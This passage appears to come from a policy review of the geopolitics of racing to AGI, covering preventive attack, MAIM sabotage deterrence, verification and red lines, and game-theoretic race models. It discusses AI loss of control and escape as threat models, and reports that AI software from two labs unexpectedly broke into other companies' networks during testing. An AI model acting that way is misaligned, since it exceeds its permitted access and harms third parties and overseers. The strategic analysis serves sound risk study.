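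Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential. The congressional commission's call for a race and the name "Super Intelligence Force" both contradict this advice. Mueller concedes that official restraint would have limited effect, because AI companies have more influence on how people see AGI and exaggerate to attract investment.

He also warns against assuming that China wants to attack. Its leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal the results and put them to better use. An attack would damage the research they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI, a doubt that a national project would remove. This is one of the few arguments in the theoretical literature that directly concern the difference between a state project and private companies.

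In the debate's opening chapter, Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period before AGI in which nobody knows how far anyone else has got. Governments can count missiles, but AI progress is hidden in datasets, private code and computing clusters. States that cannot tell what a rival is doing tend to assume the worst and act on it. Kreps concludes that a faster race might be safer, if governments could follow each other's progress through published tests and estimates of computing power. She also hopes that AGI would help leaders foresee how a crisis might escalate.

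Miles Brundage, in the chapter after Kreps's, argues that fast competition makes companies and governments cut corners on safety and security, and makes international crises likely. He and Kreps disagree partly about timing. Kreps assumed in 2025 that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long period of ambiguity that speeding up could shorten. Brundage expected AI to do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. The rapid progress of 2026 makes Kreps's estimate look far too long. If AGI is close, speeding up would avoid less ambiguity, and there is less time to set up the openness that her argument requires.

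Better information would help with bluffing and miscalculation, but it doesn't solve the commitment problem, which can cause war even when both sides know everything. In the worked example, Chinese leaders who gave the American project a 10% chance of transforming the balance of power had no reason to attack. If they learned for certain that it would succeed, the left side of the condition would rise from 0.36 to 3.6. Openness makes an attack less likely if the rival has overestimated the threat, but more likely if it has underestimated it.

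A secret national project would not fit Kreps's proposal, because it might advance quickly without being open. She rejects a single AGI under United Nations control as politically and technically implausible, and prefers separate systems with some shared standards. She also recognises that a state that reveals its progress can lose out to one that hides it.

### Denial, punishment and reassurance

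Mueller describes three ways to avert a preventive attack, a term he uses broadly enough to include cyberattacks, assassinations and covert sabotage.

One way to deter an attack is denial, which means making the attack look unlikely to succeed. The owners of a project can hide its facilities, harden them, defend them, or build enough spare capacity that losing one site doesn't matter. These measures are already in place, so a rival has less reason to doubt them than a threat. But the owners have to spend money and slow their work in advance, and the attacker can still target whatever they left unprotected. Denial is also weak against attacks that take few resources and carry little risk, since a rival may try one even if the chance of success is tiny.

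Mueller thinks the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it hard to attack effectively. Merging the companies would lose some of that advantage, unless the project kept several teams that could carry on without each other. But he expects private companies to resist paying for protection that slows them down, while a government could order its own project to pay. The later *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also centers on resilience. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever path AI development takes, and their strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down.

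The project's owners could also threaten punishment. America's nuclear and conventional forces probably do a lot to discourage a large attack on its data centres. Threatening to damage only the attacker's own AI industry might not be enough, because a state that is losing the race could willingly sacrifice its weaker project to destroy the leader's. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for a queen. But a threat to start a nuclear war over a damaged transformer would not be believable. Clear red lines can make more modest threats believable, but the rival also learns from them how far it can safely go.

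A threat of punishment works only if the victim can tell who attacked. A country could not bomb American data centres anonymously, but it might be able to corrupt a project's software or bribe one of its engineers without leaving proof. An attacker that expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear retaliation. Mueller points out that attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage, but if the project's lead is only a few months, even a small attack could erase it. Training runs and data centres also sometimes fail by accident, so a nervous government might retaliate against a country that had done nothing. Mueller regards better methods of attribution as clearly desirable. They help to deter covert attacks without giving anyone a new weapon.

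Finally, the project's owners could reassure the rival by making peace more attractive. Mueller mentions joint AI development, technology exchanges and more openness about American aims. He also mentions deliberately leaving AI infrastructure vulnerable to attack, which is part of the thinking behind MAIM. He considers reassurance more promising with other countries than with China, at least for now, because reputations change slowly and foreign governments will judge the United States more by its actions than by its words.

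He suggests that a multinational project without China might reassure Beijing somewhat if America's allies seemed likely to restrain the project. That would depend on how much power the allies had, and Forethought's Intelsat plan would give them too little for China to count on them.

Offering China itself a share of control raises the commitment problem again. If the arrangement kept the American share in the worked example from rising above 0.55, China would never gain by attacking. But the arrangement would have to survive the arrival of AGI, when the United States would need its partners least. If Washington could cancel China's seat on the board at that point, the seat would be no more binding than a promise. Mueller says that rewards work best when they are continuing and depend on good behaviour, which is difficult to arrange if one side may soon be able to do without the other.

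These methods can also undermine one another. Sharing technology may make China less suspicious but also improve its ability to attack. A hidden and heavily protected data centre is harder to sabotage but also harder for foreign inspectors to check, so if the project paused for safety reasons, China would have more trouble telling the pause from a secret training run.

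## Deterrence by threat of sabotage: the case for and against MAIM

An excluded power can threaten sabotage to deter an AGI project, just as the project's owners can use threats to deter attacks on it. The best-known plan of this kind is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They think the United States and China already roughly deter each other in this way, and they want both governments to keep this deterrence stable because they expect an unrestrained race to be worse.

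### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a great power would disable a rival's AI project if it learned that the rival was close to superintelligence. A rival that stayed in control of its AI could invent new weapons faster than anyone else could respond to them, and if it lost control, the AI might threaten every country. They argue that the great power would see both outcomes as threats to its survival, so it would act before finding out which one it faced.

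An excluded power would probably have the means to sabotage a rival's project. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the paper's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres that are too big and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies have weak security, and powerful states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. A project that tried to protect itself against all of this would fall behind its competitors.

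A government that understands its position should therefore expect rivals to wreck any bid for a monopoly on superintelligence, and so should not make one. The threat is mutual, because the United States could do the same to a Chinese project.

Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of designing their successors. They think this is the most likely way for a country to turn a lead of a few months into dominance, and also a likely way for it to lose control of its AI. MAIM is about superintelligence, so a project that stopped at AGI might not provoke sabotage. But an AGI could by definition do most AI research, so a rival might not feel safe waiting to see whether the project stopped.

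Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. They argue that its supporters assume rivals would accept permanent inferiority, or the risk that the AI kills everyone, rather than try to prevent both. The three expect hostile countermeasures and rising tension, which would undermine the security the project was meant to provide.

*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges the possible countermeasures on an escalation ladder. It starts with espionage and covert sabotage, and rises through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on AI facilities to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state would normally start with the milder measures, which gives its rival a chance to back down.

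They also propose ways to make this less dangerous:

- Governments would discuss which AI projects they consider intolerable, and explain how they would escalate.
- Companies would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- Rivals would get ways to check what a data centre was doing, including inspections with the help of AI.
- States would avoid protecting their projects so heavily that it looked like preparation for a bid for dominance.

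The last of these would be hard to accept for a government that had just put its most valuable technology in one place.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAD, a country can own thousands of nuclear weapons without provoking an attack, but using them would bring retaliation. Under MAIM, rivals would interrupt a country's development of superintelligence before it had a system to use.

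Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. He argues that the Cold War stayed cold because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to do so.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that the two schemes work differently and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons. This comparison may fit better, but it is less comforting because Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both do.

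In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that they think made MAD effective, and find that most of them are absent or doubtful in MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja answer nearly all of these points.

| What made MAD work | Wildeford and Delaney on AI | Hendrycks and Khoja's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A clear line: the launch of a weapon | Progress is gradual | Automated AI research is a usable line, and vague lines can also deter |
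| Attacks are visible | Projects may be hidden or hard to judge | States can spy, and can press each other for transparency |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could help attackers disguise themselves | Sabotage stops a project whether or not anyone identifies the saboteur |
| The victim can still retaliate | Unclear | MAIM does not depend on retaliation |
| A strike almost certainly works | Sabotage may fail | Data centres and supply chains are very exposed |
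| Nobody loses control of the weapon | AI might escape control | This is a further reason to deter its development |
| Both sides understand the situation | Not yet | Norms will change, as they did after the invention of nuclear weapons |

Hendrycks and Khoja also hold MAIM to a lower standard than MAD. MAD has had to prevent nuclear war for most of a century, but MAIM would only have to hold for some years, until states could agree on something easier to verify. That is a fair reply to anyone who rejects MAIM merely because it differs from MAD, but some of the other problems remain, including attribution. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't need attribution, but also that states can use early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A government that mistakes sabotage for an accident, or blames the wrong country, won't understand the warning.

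### Can a rival see what is happening?

A state can only sabotage the right project at the right time if it knows what its rival is doing. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it would, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which also published his reply.)

Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but Arnold thinks better algorithms, which are much harder to detect, may matter just as much. His main example is DeepSeek's R1, which surprised officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations, although it may have been predictable. A breakthrough might also come too fast for a rival to understand it and decide how to respond, and the rival may have many laboratories to watch.

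Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. A state that misses a real bid for dominance may find out too late to stop it. Arnold also imagines American officials ordering sabotage after seeing China stockpile chips, when China is only preparing a national cloud computing service. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) reports a similar false alarm in 2026. A US military analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

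False alarms could be common if real bids for dominance are rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that an intelligence agency examines 1,000 foreign AI projects, of which 50 are real bids. It recognises 90% of the real bids but also raises the alarm over 10% of the harmless projects. It would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. If 500 of the projects were real bids, only a tenth of its alarms would be false at the same rates.

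A national project eases this problem for China and worsens it for the United States. If Washington announced that it was racing to superintelligence, Chinese analysts would have far less reason to suspect a false alarm. They would also have one organisation to watch instead of several companies, although it would probably be better at keeping secrets.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is dangerous with or without MAIM, because frightened states would consider sabotage anyway. They want states to use the threat of sabotage as leverage to demand inspections. David Abecassis considers this circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If a state needs inspections to know whether its rival has crossed a line, it cannot credibly threaten to attack when the line is crossed. It could threaten something else, such as an attack on ordinary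 data centres or on targets unrelated to AI, but governments tend to resist such blackmail.

China could also use the same espionage to steal the technology. Arnold points out that, to the United States, a spy checking on the project looks very much like one copying it.

### Where the line is

Hendrycks's example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this is about the latest point at which a state could react. Under this red line, software engineering by AI would be acceptable and automated AI research would not, but the step from one to the other could be short. Abecassis also warns of "salami slicing", in which a country approaches the forbidden activity in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

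*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that the crucial role AI coding agents now play in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of AI improving itself. If so, several companies are already moving towards the line that would trigger sabotage, and nobody could say exactly when they will cross it.

The two sides disagree about how much time rivals would have to respond. Abecassis thinks an intelligence recursion could go too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals enough time. They also think states can deter each other without a precise line. For example, American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure with nuclear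 weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test how devastating it would have to be.

The example shows that a vague threat can work, but if this one has helped to deter anything, it is sabotage. A Chinese cyberattack on an American AI project would risk crossing the vague line that Hendrycks and Khoja describe.

Abecassis would put the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Rivals could see these more easily, and a strike would leave more room for error. But the line would block useful AI, and it gets harder to draw as companies build larger data centres. A size limit would now have to be above the size of the largest already running, or governments would have to shut some down.

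### Would sabotage stop the project?

Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise how vulnerable a frontier project is, but their critics argue that it could recover quickly. Abecassis notes that developers monitor training closely and can restore an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. An attack on hardware would have to spread through many different machines before anybody turned off the power. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the exercises Abecassis has watched, sabotage has slowed AI projects on both sides but never halted one, though he calls this a limited sample.

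Physical attacks could do more damage, but Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The number of those targets that matter depends on how a country organises its AI development, and merging its AI companies could reduce that number.

Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the project could instead train its models across many sites or in protected underground ones. Its algorithms would survive the loss of any building. IAPS replies that computing power is currently very centralized, and that dispersing or protecting it would take time and money, which might let China catch up. The threat of sabotage could therefore slow the project even if nobody attacked it.

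MAIM's defenders may only need to show that sabotage can delay a rival's project. One defender, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, argued that only the gap between countries matters, so stealing the model weights could count as a maiming attack. A country that catches up this way has less to fear, but the world then has two advanced projects instead of one.

But delay may not be enough to deter, as Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published about a week after the original paper. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme. If it ignores the threat, it may still lose the programme but has some chance of success, so it might as well try.

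A little algebra makes this more exact. Let M be the value to a state of getting superintelligence alone, H the value of holding back, and S the value of trying and being stopped. If sabotage stops the project with probability q, trying is worth (1 − q)M + qS. The threat deters only if this is less than H, or:

q > (M − H) / (M − S)

Suppose that M is 100 and H is 50.

| If sabotage succeeds, the state | S | Deterrence needs a chance of success above |
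|---|---|---|
| Is no worse off than if it had held back | 50 | Impossible |
| Has also wasted its investment | 40 | 83% |
| Suffers wider hostilities | 0 | 50% |
| Suffers a major war | −100 | 25% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern supports MIRI's criticism. Sabotage that only interrupts the project has to be extremely reliable to deter. Less reliable sabotage can deter only if it comes with a threat of something much worse, which is harder to believe because carrying it out would also hurt the attacker. If a state suspects that its rival will carry on in secret, holding back may be worth only 20 to it, which would raise the necessary chance of success in the third row from 50% to 80%.

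Hendrycks and Khoja don't think MAIM has to prevent every attempt. Threats against the riskiest methods, such as automated research, might push even a determined state towards safer methods. That state would also have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it refused inspections and ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would at least know what it wanted.

### Threatening a nuclear power

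China would have to threaten a country that could destroy it. Wildeford and Delaney think that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, especially since the United States could announce in advance that it would retaliate massively against sabotage. A missile strike on a data centre would be particularly dangerous because, as IAPS observes, the United States apparently could not tell whether China's long-range missiles were carrying conventional or nuclear warheads.

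Most people also regard training an AI model as legitimate and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr describe threats to sabotage AI development as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this confuses self-defence with aggression, because the coercive act is the pursuit of total dominance. They expect other governments to accept this view as they grasp the danger, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

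Rendall and colleagues are sceptical, but less so than Wildeford and Delaney. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take that risk again to avoid a rival's decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly.

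Russia could be more dangerous than China in this respect, because it has little prospect of keeping up in AI and so gains less by waiting. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country in that position might even prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting the leading project or stealing its models. A deal between the United States and China wouldn't remove that risk.

Oscar Delaney later turned the argument into three conditional claims in his essay for IAPS and estimated how likely each was:

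- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
- If so, China will attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months (about 60%).
- If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying them gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. These are one person's guesses, but they are more useful than a simple yes or no. They also imply a chance of about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down, an outcome the essay doesn't dwell on. So for every three cases in which MAIM works, there are two in which China damages the American project and the Americans carry on. Not all of the latter would end in war, since the attacks might be limited to cyberspace.

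The Chinese government does seem to be paying attention to the subject of the first claim. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. Warning of such risks is a much weaker position than expecting China to cease to be a great power.

MIRI asks why, apart from export controls, nobody has yet seen states threaten or sabotage each other's AI projects. Perhaps no project has come close enough to superintelligence, perhaps the sabotage has stayed secret, or perhaps states don't think the way MAIM requires. Mazarr favours the last explanation. In early 2026 he found that neither government seemed to think a sudden strategic defeat was approaching, and that Chinese experts mostly expected a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the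 best model.

### Restraint and resilience instead

Under Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would watch foreign AI programmes closely, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its whole society for attacks and accidents involving AI. Preparation would include better cybersecurity, protection for infrastructure such as power and water, and plans to keep essential services running. The United States would also disperse, hide and defend its AI facilities so that a rival could not expect to destroy them without retaliation.

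He thinks this would be enough because superintelligence will arrive through many small advances, at different times in different fields. Discoveries will have to be tested and factories built, so no one will gain total dominance in a single day. He thinks the greater danger is a series of separate disasters, such as an engineered disease or an AI that causes harm on its own initiative. He expected the first warnings within months. Biddle reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed that their software unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during testing. Bombing a rival's data centres would not prevent such accidents at companies at home.

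Mazarr's argument depends heavily on his forecast of slow progress, which AI's rapid automation of AI research challenges more than any other part of his case. He accepts that leaders who expected a sudden breakthrough might still be tempted to attack. The promise of restraint in his argument also faces the commitment problem, and he concedes that Washington and Beijing trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

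Frelinger and Mueller base their "AGI Rideout" strategy, which also relies on resilience, on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Nuclear forces that can ride out an attack do not have to be launched at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller similarly want the AI industry to be able to absorb an attack, and the United States to develop defences against rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. A country with such defences would have less to fear from a rival that reached AGI first, and so less reason to attack it. They also want to leave American leaders with more choices later.

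Both proposals conflict with MAIM over whether AI projects should be easy to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want projects to stay vulnerable, because a rival has less reason to panic now if it can still stop a project later. Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller want them to be hard to attack, so that rivals have no reason to try. The difficult period is the transition from vulnerable to protected. If an American project was vulnerable this year but would be safe inside a mountain next year, a frightened China would have to decide this year whether to attack. Resilience that both sides build slowly and openly would be less alarming than a sudden effort by one of them.

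The United States has not settled on either approach. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy a significant gap. It proposes specific penalties, such as sanctions, for countries that steal model weights or attack AI infrastructure. A detailed, mostly secret plan would guide officials, and a shorter, vaguer public statement would warn rivals. If the strategy worked, it would deter the sabotage that MAIM relies on.

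The United States could also try to make sabotage seem less necessary. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how it could reassure governments that fear "trampling", in which the United States uses an AI advantage to threaten their countries' survival. Its options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow and limiting officials' use of powerful AI. IAPS describes a strong version of such rules, under which the AI would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to build a successor without the same rule. Washington may not want to accept such strict limits.

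### Delay, secrecy and haste

The strongest safety argument for MAIM is that it might give researchers more time before superintelligence arrives. Barnett and Scher describe a "threat of sabotage" regime in which each country keeps its own AI capabilities low to avoid provoking the others. That would achieve much of what a single project is supposed to achieve by pausing, without any one government needing a large lead.

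Actual sabotage would be less helpful than successful threats. Suppose an American project would reach superintelligence in 24 months and China would in 32, so the lead is 8 months. If China's sabotage costs the project 6 months, superintelligence arrives 6 months later, but the American lead falls to 2 months, which is the longest the project can now pause. If the sabotage costs 12 months, China gets there first, in month 32. The world has gained only 8 months. In general, if d is the delay to the leader and L is its original lead, the first superintelligence arrives later by

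min(d, L)

If China sabotages American AI projects without slowing its own, it can therefore delay superintelligence by no more than America's lead, though the delay could be somewhat longer if China's progress depended on copying American work. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for limits on America's. Most of the safety benefit would then come from the agreement, and sabotage would be the means of getting it.

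The threat of sabotage could also speed up the race. Mazarr points out that a state which reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes might then be able to prevent the strike. A project that believes this has a strong reason to hurry through the most dangerous stage. Arnold describes a related spiral in which each side attacks early because it expects the other to do so.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that haste hampers safety work even if researchers can use AI to help them. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI to prepare for the next, more capable one. They also argue that tests for dangerous behaviour are much less useful if nobody can stop development when a test goes badly. A project that fears sabotage within a month would find it hard to stop.

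They add that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to hold developers to account. Fear of sabotage would add to that secrecy. A project might hide its data centres, limit what its staff could discuss and turn away outside safety testers for fear that they were spies. Sabotage of training could also leave developers unsure whether a model's strange behaviour came from an enemy or from the model itself.

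MAIM also weakens the better protection for model weights that supporters expect from centralization. IAPS suggests that people who favour MAIM should not want the project to reach level five, the top level of security. Weaker defences would let rivals monitor the project and stop it with a cyberattack instead of a missile. They would also make the model easier for those rivals to steal.

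## Game models and crisis exercises

Much of the argument over MAIM is about how much a government would value being first, how badly it would fare if it came second, and how much it fears a catastrophe that hits everyone. Game theorists assign numbers to these outcomes and work out what a rational government would choose. Nobody can measure the numbers for AGI, so the models are poor at forecasting. They are more useful for tracing a conclusion, such as "China will race whatever we do", back to the assumption that produces it. In crisis exercises, people play senior officials and decide what to do without a formula.

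### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Two mathematicians at RAND, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both stay silent than if both betray. In an AI race, silence corresponds to holding back and betrayal to racing.

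The trust dilemma, also called the stag hunt, looks similar. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, or each can catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who waits for it while the other chases hares goes hungry.

The payoffs for the trust dilemma below come from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. The prisoner's dilemma next to it differs in only one number.

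| What happens | Country's payoff in a trust dilemma | Country's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 2 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country scores higher by racing whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). In the trust dilemma, a country should race only if it expects its rival to. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability q, its expected score is 3q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so holding back is better if q is above one half.

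Announcing a national AGI project would do the United States little harm in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because China would race with or without an American project. In a trust dilemma, the announcement could persuade a China that would have held back to race instead. Reliable proof that the other side is holding back solves a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma a country with that proof would only see a good opportunity to race.

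### When both countries accelerate

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out which of these situations the United States and China would be in. They define AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks, and assume that it is a sharp break from earlier AI, so their threshold differs slightly from the usual one. In their model, each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, in which it makes less effort to reduce risks, and exactly one country gets AGI first.

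The model has four variables:

- A is the value of AGI to the country that gets it first.
- B is its value to the other country.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still gets AGI first when its rival accelerates. It is less than one half.
- c is the harm that both countries suffer if either accelerates, for example through misuse, loss of control or war.

If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance to 1 − x. It therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), which can be called g, and suffers the harm c. Accelerating alone pays if

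(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If the rival is already accelerating, the country suffers c whatever it does, so it always accelerates too, to gain g. When g is larger than c, the countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma. When g is smaller, they are in a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. Then g is 0.25 × 80, or 20.

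| What happens | Country's payoff if c = 10 | Country's payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 30 | 10 |

With c at 10, each country accelerates, and both end up with 50 instead of 60. With c at 30, careful development by both is stable, but each has to trust the other. Developing carefully is the better choice only if a country thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is above g/c, which here is 20/30, or 67%.

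### What the country in second place gets

In this model, the effect of including a rival on its reaction depends on B. Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive because even the loser of the race eventually gets to use AGI. An excluded power that expected the winner to dominate it would disagree. The same algebra works if B is negative, so the model can compare a power that fears domination with one that expects a share of the benefits. The table holds A at 100 and c at 30.

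| What the second country expects | B | g | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domination by the winner | −100 | 50 | No amount is enough |
| Some use of AGI | 20 | 20 | 67% |
| A large guaranteed share | 60 | 10 | 33% |

A guaranteed share makes both China and the United States less likely to rush, because losing would be less bad for either. This result is the models' clearest support for including rivals. But the commitment problem applies here too. If Chinese leaders expected the United States to break its promise after winning, they would base their calculations on the B in the first row.

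A promise also matters less if the two countries are far from equal. Abraham and colleagues treat them as identical and suggest unequal payoffs as an extension. Suppose an American project were so far ahead that accelerating would raise China's chance of being first only from 5% to 10%. With A at 100 and B at 20, China would gain 0.05 × 80, or 4. In the model, China would still accelerate if the United States did, because the only downside of speed is the shared harm. A real government would have to spend a great deal on a counterproject for such a small gain. It might prefer to steal the American project's model weights or sabotage the project, but the game includes neither option.

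The assumption that one reckless country does as much harm as two also matters a lot, and Abraham and colleagues list it among those that future work could change. Suppose the harm is 10 if one country accelerates and 40 if both do. A country whose rival was accelerating would then get 30 by holding back and 20 by accelerating too, so it would hold back. Game theorists call this situation chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. An American project could then deter a Chinese counterproject by making it too dangerous. But China would have the same reason to start first, and if neither country held back, the outcome would be the worst possible.

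### Choosing again and again

Governments can change their plans as AI advances, so Abraham and colleagues also model the two countries investing round after round until AGI arrives. Each round passes without AGI with probability p, and both countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime.

Suppose first that each country picks a pace at the start and sticks to it. Let C be what a country earns per round when both are careful, and F what it earns by accelerating alone. Careful development by both is then stable if

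((1 − p) / p) × (g − c) < C − F

In the example where c is 10, g − c is also 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, careful development has to yield only about 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, careful development has to yield 10 more. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when AGI is close, which is also when safety work is most urgent.

Countries can sustain restraint more easily if they can punish cheating. Abraham and colleagues consider a "grim trigger", under which both countries are careful until one accelerates, and from the next round on both accelerate permanently. If ordinary AI earns the same at either pace, their condition for restraint simplifies to

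c > (1 − p) × g

Here 1 − p is the chance that AGI arrives before the other country notices the cheating and responds. If that chance is 10%, a shared harm of 2 is enough to keep both countries careful. Without the threat of punishment, the harm would have to be above 20.

This makes openness valuable. A secret national project would be harder to detect, which raises 1 − p. Faster AI progress also raises it, because more can happen before anyone reacts. The threat has a drawback too, because carrying it out means starting the hasty race that both countries were trying to avoid.

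Abraham and colleagues conclude that two countries need ways to check on each other in order to cooperate, even when both think the risks outweigh the advantage of being first. In their model, a country that holds back is still building AGI, but more carefully. Inspectors would therefore have to judge how carefully a rival was building, which is harder to observe than whether it has a large data centre.

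### Sabotage as a choice

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND study, adds attacks to the game. It begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which the hostile option is sabotage. Both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated. But whatever one country does, the other does better by sabotaging it, so both choose sabotage.

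Supporters of MAIM hope fear of sabotage will keep both countries from bidding for dominance. That cannot happen in Root's first game, because the countries choose at the same time. A threat of sabotage deters only if the country making it can first see what its rival does, and leave the rival alone if it makes no bid. If sabotage is coming anyway, the rival gains no protection by holding back. Real governments can watch their rivals before acting, so Root's result does not rule MAIM out.

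Root then adds three complications that each make the competition worse. Breakthroughs on the way to AGI might produce "wonder weapons" that upset the military balance, the countries might face each other repeatedly, and either might strike first.

Repetition makes things worse here, though it can help in the model of Abraham and colleagues. One possible reason is that repetition encourages good behaviour only if the victim of cheating can retaliate in the next round, and a country whose rival had acquired a wonder weapon might not be able to. Similarly, a national project that expects to win outright has little reason to fear punishment afterwards.

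In the last version of the game, Root includes dangers that both countries share and that build up over time: misuse, AI with the wrong goals, and the spread of AGI to others. These dangers can make it worthwhile again for the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation. Such a deal between Washington and Beijing could improve safety because fewer actors would be developing AGI. It could also leave Russia or India as excluded powers facing two AGI projects instead of one.

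### Whether the race is worth winning

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) takes as given two beliefs held by supporters of a race to superintelligence: that the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. It argues that anyone who holds these beliefs should not want to race.

"The Manhattan Trap" argues that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it increased military power rapidly and undermined nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, rivals could keep up or intervene in time. The paper also argues that a decisive advantage would create three dangers. Rivals might go to war to stop the project, the project might lose control of an AI strong enough to defeat a superpower's army, and even if it kept control, whoever ran the AI might have enough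 power to end democracy at home.

To win in a way worth having, a state would have to avoid war, keep control of its AI and remain a democracy. If its chances of these were 80%, 70% and 70% (invented figures) and were independent, its chance of achieving all three would be 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 39%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which they would prefer mutual restraint to racing and would race only if they expected others to.

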